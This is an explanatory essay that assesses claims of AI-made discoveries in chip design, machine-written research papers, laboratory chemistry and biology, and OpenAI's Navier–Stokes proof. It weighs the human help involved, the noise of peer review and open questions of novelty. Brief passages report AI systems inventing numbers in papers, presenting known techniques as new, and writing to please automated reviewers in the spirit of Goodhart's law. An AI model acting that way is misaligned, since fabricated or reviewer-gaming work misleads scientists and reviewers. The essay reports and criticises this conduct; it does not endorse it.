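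Even if AlphaChip did beat Google's engineers, as Google claims, that would be poor evidence of intelligence unless it also beat annealing, a blind search like the one that produced the antennas. Learning that carries over from old blocks to new ones would be stronger evidence, since annealing doesn't do this. Google's results on unseen blocks, including Ariane and parts of TPUs, are some evidence of such learning, but the skill is limited to placement.

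### Agents that design a whole processor

Placement is one of the last steps in designing a chip. Since 2025, researchers have given language-model agents much more of the design work. *QiMeng* (2025) sets out a plan to fully automate the design of processors and their basic software, using a system that would eventually improve itself. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) describes a set of agents that write and check a circuit's code, then turn it into a physical layout with open-source tools.

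*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how a system from the start-up Verkor turned a 219-word specification into a finished chip layout in 12 hours. The specification asked for a small processor that uses RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can execute. The system drafted a design, reviewed it, wrote the circuit code and tested each part. It then ran programs on the simulated processor and compared every step with Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator. When the results differed, it traced the fault and fixed it. In one case, the processor was executing instructions that it should have discarded after a jump. Finally, the system revised the design until the layout ran fast enough in the timing software.

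People gave the system more help than one would guess from the document's word count. The document prescribed a simple five-stage design, named the layout software and set numerical targets. When Krishna and colleagues left out one of those targets, the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a much slower processor. Spike supplied the right answer at every step, so the task had unusually good feedback. The system chose a fast multiplier and a way of handling branches on its own, but it also made beginners' mistakes, once reasoning that fewer lines of code would make a faster circuit. Krishna and colleagues conclude that it still needs experienced human architects to guide it.

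The result was a layout file, not a manufactured chip. The design software estimated that the processor would run at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target, and it scored about the same on a standard test as an Intel Celeron that Verkor dates to 2011. That comparison favours Verkor's processor, because the Celeron was a working product made with much older technology, while Verkor's figures assume an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Verkor says a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months, so designing a small core in 12 hours is little evidence of how the system compares with such a team.

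Novelty is doubtful too. Verkor's follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), acknowledges an industry objection that the underlying language models may have seen open RISC-V designs in training. In about 80 hours, the improved system designed an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method for compressing the working memory of language models. This is harder to explain by training data, because such accelerators are much rarer in old code than five-stage processors, but Verkor again chose the task and judged the result.

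Some agents' designs have run on physical hardware. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that improved a simple RISC-V processor and tested it on a rewirable chip, the kind of device Thompson used for his tone detector. This catches errors that a simulator might miss, without the cost of manufacturing a chip. The agents wrote and checked the circuit code, and their recorded work includes 115 simulations and four runs on the board. A person set the goals at each stage, approved the work and decided when to stop. That person also suggested running several instructions at once and out of order, two of the main differences between a fast modern processor and a simple one.

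## Research papers written by machines

No formula can score the quality of a research paper the way a simulator can score an antenna or a chip layout. Scientists rely instead on peer review, in which a few other researchers read a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Acceptance is therefore an obvious test for a machine that does science. In 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced that a paper written entirely by its system, the AI Scientist, had passed peer review. Much of the argument since then has been about how much peer review can show.

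### From idea to manuscript

The AI Scientist runs on existing language models. It does research on machine learning because it can run those experiments entirely on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes two versions. The first, from 2024, proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches a database of published papers and drops any idea that looks too similar to existing work. It then modifies a starting program written by a person, runs up to five experiments, and tries up to four times to repair each one that crashes. It uses its notes and graphs to fill in a blank conference template section by section. A separate program called the Automated Reviewer then produces five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject the paper.

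Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested this version independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They had expected to give it only a prompt, but had to supply a working experiment in a special format and two starting ideas.

Five of the 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Another was supposed to save energy, but it used more computing power and reported better accuracy instead. The novelty check relied on simple keyword searches and passed well-known techniques as new. The finished papers cited a median of five sources, and several contained invented numbers. Beel and colleagues compare the quality to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". But each paper took only $6 to $15 and 3.5 hours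 of human work to produce, and they think many reviewers who read one superficially would struggle to tell that a machine had written it.

The second version does without the human-written program. It explores a tree of experiments instead of a single line (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Scientist-v2*). At each point in the tree, a language model writes a plan and the code to carry it out. If the code crashes, the system marks that point as faulty. If the code runs, the system draws graphs, and a model that can read images checks them for problems such as missing labels. The system then extends several points at once, sometimes choosing a faulty one to repair and otherwise choosing those that look most promising.

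It does this in four stages. It builds a working prototype, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which matter. After each stage, a language model picks the best result as the starting point for the next. This resembles the evolutionary searches that produced antennas and filters, except that a language model proposes the changes and judges the results, whereas those searches used a measured score.

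### One paper out of three

With the organisers' agreement, Sakana tested the second version of the AI Scientist at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading machine-learning conferences. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers about methods that had given disappointing results. The AI Scientist produced three of the 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some papers might be machine-written, but not which ones.

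People edited none of the code or text, but they influenced the topics and chose which papers to submit. According to Yamada and colleagues, the system produced about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme. The team then changed the prompt to ask for more practical topics, such as farming and finance, and got about 20 more. They picked three of the roughly 40 ideas, had the system write several versions of a paper on each, and submitted the best version of each.

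Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists the reviewers' scores out of ten. A paper on training neural networks to combine familiar parts in new ways got 6, 7 and 6, which was above the average acceptance threshold. One on detecting crop pests got 3, 7 and 4, and one on mislabelled data got 3, 3 and 3. Sakana withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled whether to publish machine-written work. Sakana acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers therefore never made the final check, when they could still have rejected the paper. Lu and colleagues report that the organisers would very likely have accepted it.

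The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Sakana's own researchers concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, agreed with other experts that the successful paper was mediocre, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

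The successful paper tested whether a penalty during training would help a network handle new arithmetic expressions, and found that it didn't. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test examples overlapped with the training examples, which could make the results unreliable. Neither of the two reviews they reprint mentions this. Yamada and colleagues also found the paper unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to, and warned that readers might take it to be the hidden state, the network's running memory of the input. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake. In the other reprinted review, the reviewer gave the paper a 6 and chose a confidence level defined as "quite likely" to have missed central parts of the paper.

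Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that because people made some of the choices, the trial showed what "humans plus AI" can do, not what AI can do alone (*Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*). Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They point out that the system would have written the same paper without them, along with the ones they discarded. That fairly answers who wrote the paper, but telling a promising result from a poor one is a large part of a scientist's skill, and people supplied some of it here.

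Machines have since contributed to papers at main conferences, with more human help. In 2025 the company Intology reported that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that people helped prepare Zochi's manuscript and answer the reviewers. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper accepted for a talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. That paper's human authors checked and edited it thoroughly, and describe the system as a tool they used.

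### What one acceptance is worth

The organisers of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, have twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 they sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) recount in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that received two decisions, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% when the conference repeated the experiment in 2021.

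This sounds better than it is, because most submissions fail and the committees can easily agree on many of those. In 2021 the acceptance rate was 22.7%. If each committee accepted that share, the papers that both accepted made up:

22.7% − (23.0% ÷ 2) = 11.2% of submissions

A paper that one committee accepted had only a 49% chance of being accepted by the other (11.2 ÷ 22.7), compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected (11.5 ÷ 77.3). Reviewing was much better than a lottery, in which the committees would have disagreed on 35% of papers, but about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by different reviewers.

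NeurIPS was about 3.3 times as likely to accept a paper that a second committee would also accept as one that the second committee would reject, so acceptance there is useful but far from decisive evidence about a paper. Acceptance at a workshop is weaker evidence. If a typical submission has a 70% chance of acceptance, even a paper that is certain to get in is only 1.4 times as likely to be accepted (1 ÷ 0.7). The AI Scientist's success at the workshop is therefore little evidence that its paper was better than a typical submission there. Mike Cook of King's College London also said in the TechCrunch report that junior researchers often review for new workshops.

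Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. If each paper has a 15% chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, a system has a 39% chance of at least one acceptance from three submissions and an 80% chance from ten. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many papers that are cheap to produce and announce only the successes. Sakana disclosed all three of its results, so this criticism does not apply to its submissions.

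A defender of the machines can reply that human researchers face the same noisy review process. Universities hire and promote people for papers that other reviewers would have rejected, and the role of luck is seldom noted. On this view, counting an acceptance for a person but dismissing the same acceptance for a machine would be a double standard.

The reply is right about a single paper. If the reviewers did not know who wrote it, their verdict means as much for a machine's paper as for a person's. But employers rarely judge a researcher by one paper. They look at years of work, listen to talks and ask questions, much as Turing's examiner questioned the writer of the sonnet. A machine, unlike a person, could also produce dozens of papers over a weekend and submit the best three.

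It would be fairer to judge machines on a longer record too. A developer could announce in advance that it will submit 100 papers to a main conference, without human selection, and then publish every decision. The luck of individual reviews would mostly average out. If the conference accepted the papers at its usual rate, the system would have matched the typical researcher who submits there, which is still well below the level of Altman's "smartest scientists".

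### Writing to please the reviewer

Another problem, which averaging cannot remove, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. AlphaChip's reward had a similar weakness, since a chip layout could score well without being faster. Clear prose, a tidy format and a frank list of limitations used to be signs that a competent researcher had done the work. A language model can produce all of them with little effort, so a poor study is more likely to pass review.

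*Paper Pilot* (2026) describes CycleResearcher, a model that learns to write papers by reinforcement learning, with feedback from an automated reviewer. High marks from that reviewer show that the training worked, but they are poor evidence that the science is sound. *Paper Pilot* argues that such reviewers can find gaps and inconsistencies but should not have the authority to certify a paper as valid. Sakana itself has warned against letting the technology develop to the point where its only purpose is to pass peer review.

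The Automated Reviewer shows how much a paper's assessment can depend on the choice of judge. Sakana AI claims that it "matches human performance", based largely on its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that it would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject. It reached 69% on past ICLR decisions, while human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment reached 66%. But the two make different mistakes. The Automated Reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, and 52% in a test on papers from 2025, which its training data could not have included. The figure for human reviewers was 17%.

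Lu and colleagues also use this reviewer to show that the AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models. The trend may well be real, and the reviewer distinguishes good papers from bad ones better than chance. But its approval is a low standard, so human reviewers would need to confirm the improvement.

In 2025, Stanford University and the company Together AI organised Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems were the primary authors and reviewers, with people as co-authors and additional reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), by the organisers, explains that other conferences and journals ban AI co-authors and reviewers, and that researchers often hide their use of AI, which makes its abilities hard to study.

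According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the AI reviewers were versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the organisers adapted by showing them sample reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. These reviewers may reproduce human reviewers' habits, including bad habits. An author system and a reviewer that run on the same model may also rate the same kinds of paper highly, even if nobody tuned them to agree. An acceptance from the AI reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than one from independent human experts, though the open format makes it easier to compare the two kinds of reviewer.

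### Two questions without published answers

Kirgis and colleagues, a team led from Princeton, tried to find a better judge. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, and gave each question to an AI agent, so the agents could not look up the findings. They then asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the agents' answers as they would conference submissions. These reviewers had spent months on the same problems. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

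The first question was whether researchers could break a language model's persona (its stable patterns of behaviour) into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off only when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions worse.

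Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full web access. It could send drafts to automated reviewers, including a second agent that was given only the finished paper.

The agents did almost all the engineering unaided. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. People fixed one fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The team found no sign that the agents had faked results to get a better score. The human authors recognised the agents' first hypotheses as close to their own early ideas.

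The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. He called this "proof by example". The agent also proposed another alarm that ignored the model's inner workings, but Nguyen thought it merely repeated earlier researchers' methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, that alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in data but only 0.60 on real ones.

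David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, thought the agent had no good reason for picking its five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful". It had trained models on text typical of a trait and measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which could make its control over the trait look better than it was. The paper also reported that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method, so Africa could not see what problem it solved. He did find it significant that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it give harmful answers.

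The agents' records show how promising starts led to weak papers. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours, often on thin evidence, and spent most of the remaining time supporting a negative conclusion. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of review, and it raised many of the faults that Nguyen and Africa later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a new approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which alone would have led to their rejection.

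Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, in case the first harness had caused the poor results. This agent found a real dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and contributed nothing new. Verkor's agents could use a simulator to locate errors in their processor. The research agents identified their papers as weak but had no similar feedback to help them find a better idea.

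Ross King's group built Adam, a robot that ran its own yeast experiments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), King argues that a language model that writes a research paper is not necessarily an AI scientist, because a scientist must also revise hypotheses in light of experiments. The agents in the shadow evaluation gave up hypotheses readily but were poor at replacing them with better ones.

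Two papers are a small sample, and both questions called for unusually open-ended work. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and had their own approaches to defend. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a real review. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the automated reviewers found many of the same faults. But those reviewers rejected nearly every agent paper they saw, so it is unclear whether they would have recognised a good one.

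The study also lacks a human control, since nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days to answer it. The original researchers had months and far more computing power for training, and a capable researcher new to the topic might have failed too. The results apply only to the models tested. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer systems.

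## Laboratory discoveries credited to AI

Experiments should test a machine's ideas more reliably than peer review does, because good prose can lead a reviewer to overlook weak research but has no effect on whether a chemical reaction works. People still have to interpret the result and check whether it was already known. Three prominent claims since 2023 have had problems with one or both of these steps.

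### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days and succeeded with 41.

People built the laboratory and chose as targets compounds that computers had predicted would be stable. For each target, programs trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray machine. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program proposed a different recipe.

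X-rays can identify a crystal because its atoms lie in regularly spaced layers. The rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which Bragg's law gives:

nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. A powder produces a row of peaks. Their positions show the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. A compound that has never been made has no measured pattern, so the A-Lab's software calculated one from the predicted structure. Machine-learning models then estimated which compounds the product contained. Another program checked the estimate by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one.

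Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, wrote on X soon after publication that the paper had "very serious problems". Chemistry World reports that Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then offered to work with him on a fuller analysis. In the resulting paper, Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues (2024) examined all the claimed products and concluded that none was a new material.

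Some of the fits between calculated and measured patterns were poor, but the larger problem was disorder. A prediction may give two metals separate positions in the crystal, but in a real sample they often share the same positions at random, which produces a more symmetrical structure with the same composition. The two structures have similar main peaks, and the weak extra peaks of the ordered one are easy to miss. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

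Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that people could analyse the patterns better but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski and colleagues first published the paper with "novel materials" in its title. In the text, they described the targets as new to the lab, meaning they were absent from the data used to train its recipe programs.

*Nature* has since published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the concerns about both identification and novelty. They now describe the compounds only as new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the title no longer contains the word "novel". According to Briefly's *Author correction*, a summary of the document, a manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive.

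The correction upholds most of the identifications but drops the claim of discovery. Making about 36 intended compounds in 17 days is still impressive automation. It is weaker evidence of scientific ability, because the mistakes were in interpreting the results, where a trained crystallographer would have been most useful.

### Google's AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses, and people run the experiments. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes the system as a group of agents that run on Gemini 2.0. Some agents search the literature, draft hypotheses and criticise them. Another runs a tournament that compares pairs of hypotheses in simulated debates and adjusts their scores, as in chess ratings. The system then refines the leading hypotheses and repeats the cycle.

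José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London gave it a question their team had already answered in unpublished work. The question was about cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A given tail fits only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same cf-PICIs turned up in different species.

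The team had found that cf-PICIs build their own heads and release them from the cell without tails. The heads then pick up tails from the phages of different species, which lets them enter different bacteria.

The co-scientist received a page of background, the question and some earlier papers, but none of the unpublished results. Within two days, it had produced its top-ranked hypothesis, that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to widen their host range. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said it did not. The team also began to investigate another of the system's hypotheses, which the researchers had never considered.

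*New Scientist* pointed out in 2025 that earlier work had come close to the discovery. The papers supplied to the system included the team's own 2023 study, whose title already stated that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread. At that time, the researchers thought that the elements took tails only from phages in the same cell. The remaining step was to recognize that the tails could come from elsewhere, and not sharing this assumption may have helped the system. Penadés himself said that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

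So the system had only a small inference to make, although experts had gone years without making it. The decade included the experiments that proved the hypothesis, so the popular comparison between two days and a decade is misleading. A fairer comparison would be to give several microbiologists outside the team the same page and papers and see what they proposed in two days.

The test had a great advantage over peer review because experiments had already established the answer, so nobody had to judge the hypothesis by how plausible it sounded. But the question implied that there was a mechanism to find, and one success doesn't show how often the system would succeed on other questions. *Cell* published both the experiments and the comparison with the co-scientist in 2025, and the finding itself is not in dispute.

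### The enzyme system that two groups describe

In spring 2026, Anthropic formed a group to do biology research with its Claude models and built the group a laboratory. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene is found in certain phages, beside a gene for a protein of unknown function and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic calls the whole arrangement ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

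Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that researchers told Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterised. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20 and wrote reports on those. One agent noticed the repeats in raw DNA, counted them, measured the gaps and checked the literature for an earlier description. The search used about 210 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, or roughly 220,000 per agent.

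Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists carried out all the experiments. They found that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs, as CRISPR repeats do. Anthropic published the results as a preprint, without peer review, and says that the function of ART is unknown.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that the company claims only that Claude was the first to recognise key features of the system around it. Some biologists thought that this fell short of a discovery. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, cites a biologist's widely shared post which argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easier than working out what it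 does. Experiments so far have not settled what this cluster does.

Outside scientists also disagreed about how much of the work was Claude's. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that the system had to judge for itself what was interesting, which he called a real shift from being told to analyse a dataset. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Both comments appear in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

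Days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude, according to a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Russian news site The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports Mestre's account that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts about the enzymes. In the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he says that Claude could also access his project files on Google Drive and his Slack messages,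 and that the overlap includes the same genes in the same viruses.

Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot prove that it did. He told CNN that information about the research might have reached the model through training, but he thinks it is more likely that people gave the search much more direction and prior knowledge than the announcement suggests. In Sabah, he points out that the prompt was narrow and that experts had already prepared the dataset.

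Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations and that the company's biologists had no access to those conversations. The first point doesn't conflict with Mestre's account, since his work was unpublished. No outsider has confirmed the other two.

The overlap alone is weak evidence of a leak. Mestre says his group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Claude reportedly found for itself, and two competent searches of the same data may well reach the same result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. But if several groups could find the pattern, finding it is weaker evidence of Claude's originality.

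A second result from the same company followed in November. Animal cells contain thousands of vaults, hollow protein shells whose purpose nobody knows. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found candidates in bacteria, in single-celled organisms called archaea, and in phages. It then helped choose 44 genes to test. iXBT's *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that researchers could purify protein from 15 of them, and that electron microscopy confirmed that seven of those proteins formed vault-like particles.

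The experiment could have failed for every gene, so it is a better test of the predictions than anything yet published about ART. It is still unclear how much credit Claude deserves. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, finds it hard to separate Claude's contribution from the effect of the company's money, according to *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) on the Hungarian site Qubit. Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas says that earlier research had already pointed to such proteins in bacteria and phages, and that the real advance was showing that they assemble. Mestre has complained about this result too, because he had been using Claude to develop software that models how such proteins assemble. Anthropic again denies that his work played any part.

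### Retrieval, recombination and the record of inputs

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. The A-Lab's compounds were new to its software, though chemists may have known many of them for years. ART was new to the public, but it was not new to Claude if Mestre's drafts had somehow reached the model.

This worry applies to almost anything a language model produces. A model is trained on far more text than a person could read, so a result that nobody recognises may come from an obscure source (retrieval) or combine pieces of several sources (recombination). Mathematicians have made similar complaints about OpenAI's recent proof.

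Defenders of AI answer that people also recombine what they have learnt, much as Turing answered Lovelace. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to improved blood flow, while others described poor blood flow in Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which fingers turn white in the cold. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Although every fact Swanson used was already in print, the idea of treating Raynaud's with fish oil was his own, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

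That is a good answer about recombination. Picking out the few facts that belong together, from among millions, is a large part of research, and the co-scientist deserves some credit for it. But Swanson's example doesn't address retrieval. A student who copies a supervisor's unpublished draft has discovered nothing, and a system that has seen the answer will probably produce it whether or not it could have worked it out. Some cases fall between recombination and retrieval. A passing remark that the DNA beside a certain enzyme looks odd would not contain the discovery, but it could narrow a search from 200,000 enzymes to one.

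To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need a record of what went into the system:

- every prompt, with the documents and data that came with it, and who had prepared them
- a log of the files and web pages that the agents opened
- the reports on all 20 candidates and any earlier runs, to show how much people selected afterwards
- the training data, or at least the result of an independent auditor's search through it

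In Mestre's case, an auditor could search data from before the discovery for his drafts and for "jumbotrons", his group's name for the system. Finding them would greatly strengthen his suspicion, but their absence would be weaker evidence against it, because the same information might appear in other words.

Removing an input and running the system again would be more informative. Google could give the co-scientist the same question with no access to the 2023 paper or anything published since. This test is harder to run for ART because Mestre has worked with Anthropic's models for three years, and a model old enough to predate his uploads would probably be too weak to carry out the search. Arranging the test beforehand is easier. Scientists could deposit a dated copy of an unpublished result with a third party, keep the result away from every AI system, and then give a model only the question.

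## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its release of hundreds of papers

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean, so, unlike in the laboratory cases, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it or the company that owns the AI. It is still hard to decide who did the work and whether it was new. People argued bitterly in public over both questions in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

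### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation rules out compression.

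The difficulty comes from the term (u · ∇)u, through which the fluid's velocity affects how that velocity changes. This term can gather energy into ever smaller and faster swirls, while viscosity spreads the energy out again. If viscosity doesn't spread it fast enough, the velocity somewhere becomes infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up or singularity. Real water can't do this, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains that the French mathematician Jean Leray showed in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. He could not show that it stays smooth for ever.

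In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offered $1 million for an answer. Its official statement of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, accepts any one of four:

- (A) With no outside force, a smooth flow in unlimited space stays smooth for ever.
- (B) The same is true in a periodic space, where the flow repeats in every direction like a wallpaper pattern.
- (C) In unlimited space, some smooth flow breaks down, possibly under a smooth outside force.
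- (D) The same kind of breakdown happens in a periodic space.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims to prove (C) and (D). In its solution, a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and grows longer and thinner, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite. The hard part was making terms in the equations that grow without limit cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

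Of the four options, (A) and (C) can both be true. Proving that a flow breaks down under a carefully designed force does not settle whether any flow breaks down by itself, which is what most specialists wanted to know. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Ten days after the announcement, three other mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without such a force. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, defends the forced version, arguing that every known fluid is under some outside force, though no natural force resembles the one in the proof.

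Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. So OpenAI's system seems to have answered Clay's question, though not the one that specialists cared about most. Howlett calls the outside force a loophole that the language model found and exploited. But OpenAI says its staff gave all four versions to separate groups of agents, which would mean that the agents didn't find the loophole themselves.

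### How the agents worked

Since 28 August, OpenAI had been training a new internal model that it describes as "significantly more capable" than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few other hard problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and agents in the same group could message each other.

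One of the easier problems was whether a blow-up can happen in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found a blow-up with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

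The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once. It found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages.

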